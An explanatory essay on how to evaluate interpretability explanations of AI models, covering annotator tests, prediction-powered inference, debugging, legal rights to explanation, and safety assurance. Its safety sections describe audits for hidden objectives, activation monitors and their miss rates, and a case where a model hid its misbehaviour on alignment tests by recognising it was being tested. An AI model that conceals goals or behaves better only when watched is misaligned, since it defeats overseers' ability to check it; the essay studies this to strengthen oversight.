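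Researchers tried the test on six models from 2024. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets, sometimes only after the researchers added examples to the prompt. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Researchers therefore need to run a separate test for each kind of rating.

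*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people rate different items, as often happens with crowd workers. It repeatedly draws small panels of human ratings, replaces one rating in each with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panels falls appreciably. About 100 items were often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended most on the task.

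Both tests treat people's shared judgement as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose between categories, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's answer. A model would therefore do worse if it correctly rejected a description that most raters accepted, and do well if it shared their mistakes. Random mistakes instead make raters disagree with each other. When they disagree a great deal, even a good model is unlikely to pass, which can alert the researcher to unclear instructions or unsuitable raters.

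### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A machine's labels can be useful even if they are not good enough to replace people's. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines machine labels for a large collection with human labels for a small part of it. The method uses the human labels to estimate the machine's average error, then corrects the overall result by that amount. The margin of error is valid whatever model made the labels, though better machine labels make it smaller.

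For an average, *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, gives the formula as

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

The first term is the average of the machine's labels, f(Xⱼ), over all N items. The second is the average difference between the human label, Yᵢ, and the machine's label on the n items that people checked.

Suppose a language model judges 100,000 descriptions and passes 84% of them. People check a random 400 and find that the model wrongly passed 40 (10%) and wrongly failed 4 (1%). The correction is −0.10 + 0.01 = −0.09, so the estimated share of good descriptions is 75%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 checks, so the 95% margin of error is

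1.96 × √[(0.11 − 0.09²) / 400] ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The 0.11 is the share of checked items on which the model was wrong. With the human labels alone, the margin would be

1.96 × √[(0.75 × 0.25) / 400] ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. People would have to check about 740 descriptions to reach 3.1 points without the model, so its labels saved them about 340 checks.

A poor model can make the estimate less precise. If the model had wrongly passed 17% of the checked descriptions and wrongly failed 8%, the corrected rate would still be 75%, but the margin would grow to 4.8 points, more than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by weighting the machine's labels according to their quality. In this example, multiplying every machine label in the formula by 0.3 would reduce the margin to 4.1 points.

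The method corrects the total but not the individual labels. About 10,000 of the 84,000 descriptions that passed in the original example are still wrong, and the calculation doesn't identify them. The method is therefore suitable for reporting what share of a model's features have good descriptions, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular description. It also requires a random sample and treats the human labels as correct. A researcher using crowd workers who give wrong answers 23% of the time would first need to combine several workers' answers to each item.

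### What each purpose requires

These tools help once someone has decided what to measure and how much error is tolerable. The answers differ for five common purposes.

| Purpose | What matters most | Cost of an error | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening many components | Missing few relevant ones | Small for a false alarm, hidden for a miss | Software checks everything, and people check a random sample |
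| Debugging | Finding a change that fixes the fault | Usually one wasted experiment | The developer, by running the model again |
| A scientific claim about a mechanism | Faithfulness | Other researchers build on a mistake | Independent researchers, using interventions |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected | Faithfulness, in terms the person can use | The person cannot correct or contest the decision | Software for each case, people for the wording, and a regulator or court in a dispute |
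| Safety assurance | A known rate of missed problems | Possibly severe and irreversible harm | Several different methods, and people from outside the developer |

### Screening many components

A person cannot read the activity of hundreds of thousands of components, so software has to label them first. A rough label is usually enough to decide whether a component is worth examining closely. If the label is wrong, the person who examines the component will probably notice.

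A reviewer who reads only the software's shortlist of components can find false alarms but not misses, so some of the human time should go to a random sample of the discards. If the software discards 100,000 components and a reviewer finds nothing relevant in a random sample of 300, as many as 1% of the discards (about 3/300, with 95% confidence), or 1,000 components, could still be relevant. This would not bother a researcher who wanted a few good examples, but it would matter a lot to one who wanted to claim that the model has no component for recognising tests.

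### Debugging

A developer can act on an explanation and see whether the fault disappears, so it matters little whether the explanation came from a heatmap, an agent or a colleague, or even whether it was faithful in every detail. The useful comparison is how much time each source takes per fault fixed, including time spent on false leads.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complicated tools only if those fail. The case of the misread random-number code supports this advice, because renaming two variables revealed the cause, whereas tools that read the model's activity did not help an agent predict such effects.

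In debugging, a test that is too easy can make a failed fix look successful. Suppose a developer sees the metal token highlighted in a heatmap and crops it out of every chest X-ray. The retrained pneumonia classifier still does well on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, so the developer considers the problem solved. But many other parts of the image also identify the hospital, so the classifier can still rely on them, and the fault would appear only on X-rays from other hospitals. Choosing X-rays that would expose it requires knowing how hospitals differ, so a radiologist may contribute more than a better attribution method.

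Wrong ideas also become expensive when each test means retraining a large model. A second opinion is then worth getting before the experiment.

### A scientific claim about a mechanism

People will rely on a published interpretation without repeating the work, and it may also enter the training data of the language models that later check such claims. Readers therefore need evidence that the interpretation is faithful, which agreement among raters can't provide. For example, if experts had served as the raters, an annotator test would have scored a model higher for repeating their doubtful "previous-token" label.

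Better evidence comes from an intervention whose result would differ if a rival explanation were true. Nanda and colleagues mention the claim that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply. Removing an unrelated direction of the same size would be a sensible control, because any damage might stop a model from refusing.

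An agent can run hundreds of such interventions, but HYVE's failures show that agents sometimes plan tests that cannot distinguish between rival explanations. A practical division of labour is for people to write down, before the agent starts, the rival explanations and the result each predicts. Researchers with no stake in the claim should then repeat the work on different texts. They also need access to the failed attempts, since an agent that tries 50 explanations will probably find one that fits by luck.

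Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that scientists can spend hours studying an explanation, whereas a doctor at the bedside may have very little time. A description written for scientists can therefore include exceptions and weak effects, even if these would lead an automatic scorer to make mistakes and lower the description's score.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The applicant who receives an explanation usually has no access to the model and cannot test what the lender says. European law gives such people some protection. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that new European rules, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would create a "right to explanation" by 2018. Lawyers later argued about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

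The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed the right to an explanation of automated decisions in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit inadequate. The Court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

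The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible reason that played no role in the decision would not meet the duty. The suggestion about changed data also fits the mathematics of attribution, because the loan applicant could not learn from scores alone whether clearing one mark from their record would help. Software can run the program on altered records for every applicant before a letter goes out.

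Software is less able to decide which changes a letter should mention. An applicant can pay off a debt but cannot become ten years older, and a letter that lists 40 possible changes may be accurate but unreadable. The lender also needs to find out whether applicants understand the letters. The best test is application-grounded, which means giving real letters to people like the recipients and asking what they would do next. A language model's rating of a letter as clear is weak evidence, because the model may already contain information about how credit scoring works.

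Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions based on output from most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

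Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article relies on the definition of a high-risk system, so its practical effect depends on when those rules apply.

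The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, whereas Article 86 can also cover an official who reads a model's score and then decides. A full explanation of such a decision has to include the official's reasoning as well as the model's. The official's part is harder to check, because an investigator can rerun the model with one fact changed but cannot make the official forget the case and decide again. People also often give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasons. Notes the official made at the time, before anyone complained, would be better evidence than a later account.

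### Safety assurance

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs to know how often the checks would miss a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find hidden objectives 42% of the time, as Anthropic's combined agents did in one test, a search that finds nothing leaves a probability of

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

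A clean report has reduced the risk only from 10% to 6%. If the auditors succeeded 90% of the time, it would fall to about 1%. The success rate has to be measured on planted problems, which may be easier to find than natural ones, so even these figures could be too optimistic.

The same question arises for monitors, which watch a model while people use it. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives these monitors much of its attention. For years, the team's main aim was to understand neural networks fully by taking them apart. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only a model's words may miss what a monitor of its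 internal activity could detect.

In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Until evaluation shows how often such a monitor misses problems, it is safer to use it as an additional check than as the main one. It can still catch problems that other checks miss, but using it as the main check would also require good reason to trust it when it finds nothing.

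Tools that translate activations into text need particular caution because of how they are trained. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt, and anyone who uses the tool for safety should do the same.

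People have to review the alarms that an automated monitor raises, and there can be too many. Suppose 10 of a million actions by a model are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 9 would be real. At a minute each, a person would need about 170 hours to read them. A second automated check could shorten the list, but it would help most if it made different mistakes from the first, and two tools that read the same activations may well make the same ones.

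The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. This is a good reason to involve people outside the company. A developer under pressure to release a model has an interest in accepting a clean report, and an outside auditor can plant problems that the developer's own team does not know about.

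### Useful tasks or human understanding

Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they perform useful tasks. Since future models don't exist yet, these have to be proxy tasks on current models. They propose choosing a task by asking whether success would convince you that you had made progress towards the larger goal.

The team came to this view through its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It judged SAEs largely by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but the team could not tell how useful the improvement was. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but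 has given them lower priority.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat it. The researchers understood only a small part of the model's processing, but this was enough to show that the original result was misleading. The 8% is less certain, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, which Nanda and colleagues describe as a core difficulty to rule out.

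By this standard, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced an explanation, and automation should take over any task it does better. The weakness is that researchers may optimise for the proxy. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more subtly.

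Critics object more fundamentally that human understanding is itself the goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay replying to this approach, argues that the two aims don't coexist in practice. Interpretability tools take extra work and have to compete with methods that use only inputs and outputs. The tools that stay in use are the ones that outperform those methods, and they may not produce understanding. The essay argues that natural-language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

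In the online discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter named Richard defended research driven by curiosity. He argued that the most important scientific advances seldom begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right, since rare discoveries may matter more than many small steps. But famous successes are a biased sample, because they leave out the curious people whose work led nowhere.

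Nanda and colleagues allow for projects that begin with curiosity. They recommend setting a time limit, ideally two weeks for their own projects, and then checking the insight with a task. A correct prediction about an intervention counts as a check, so the task need not be a commercial benchmark. But two weeks is too short for the kind of discovery Richard has in mind, and a team that strictly followed this advice would probably abandon such work early.

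If human understanding is the goal, an automated explanation succeeds only when a person learns from it. An agent's report that no one can follow would fail, even if it were true and helped another program fix the model. The person's understanding still needs to be tested, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. One test is to have someone study the explanation, put it away, and predict the results of interventions they haven't seen. Testing every feature this way would take too much time, so a team with this goal would have to choose a few mechanisms for people to study in depth, and could use automation to find them.
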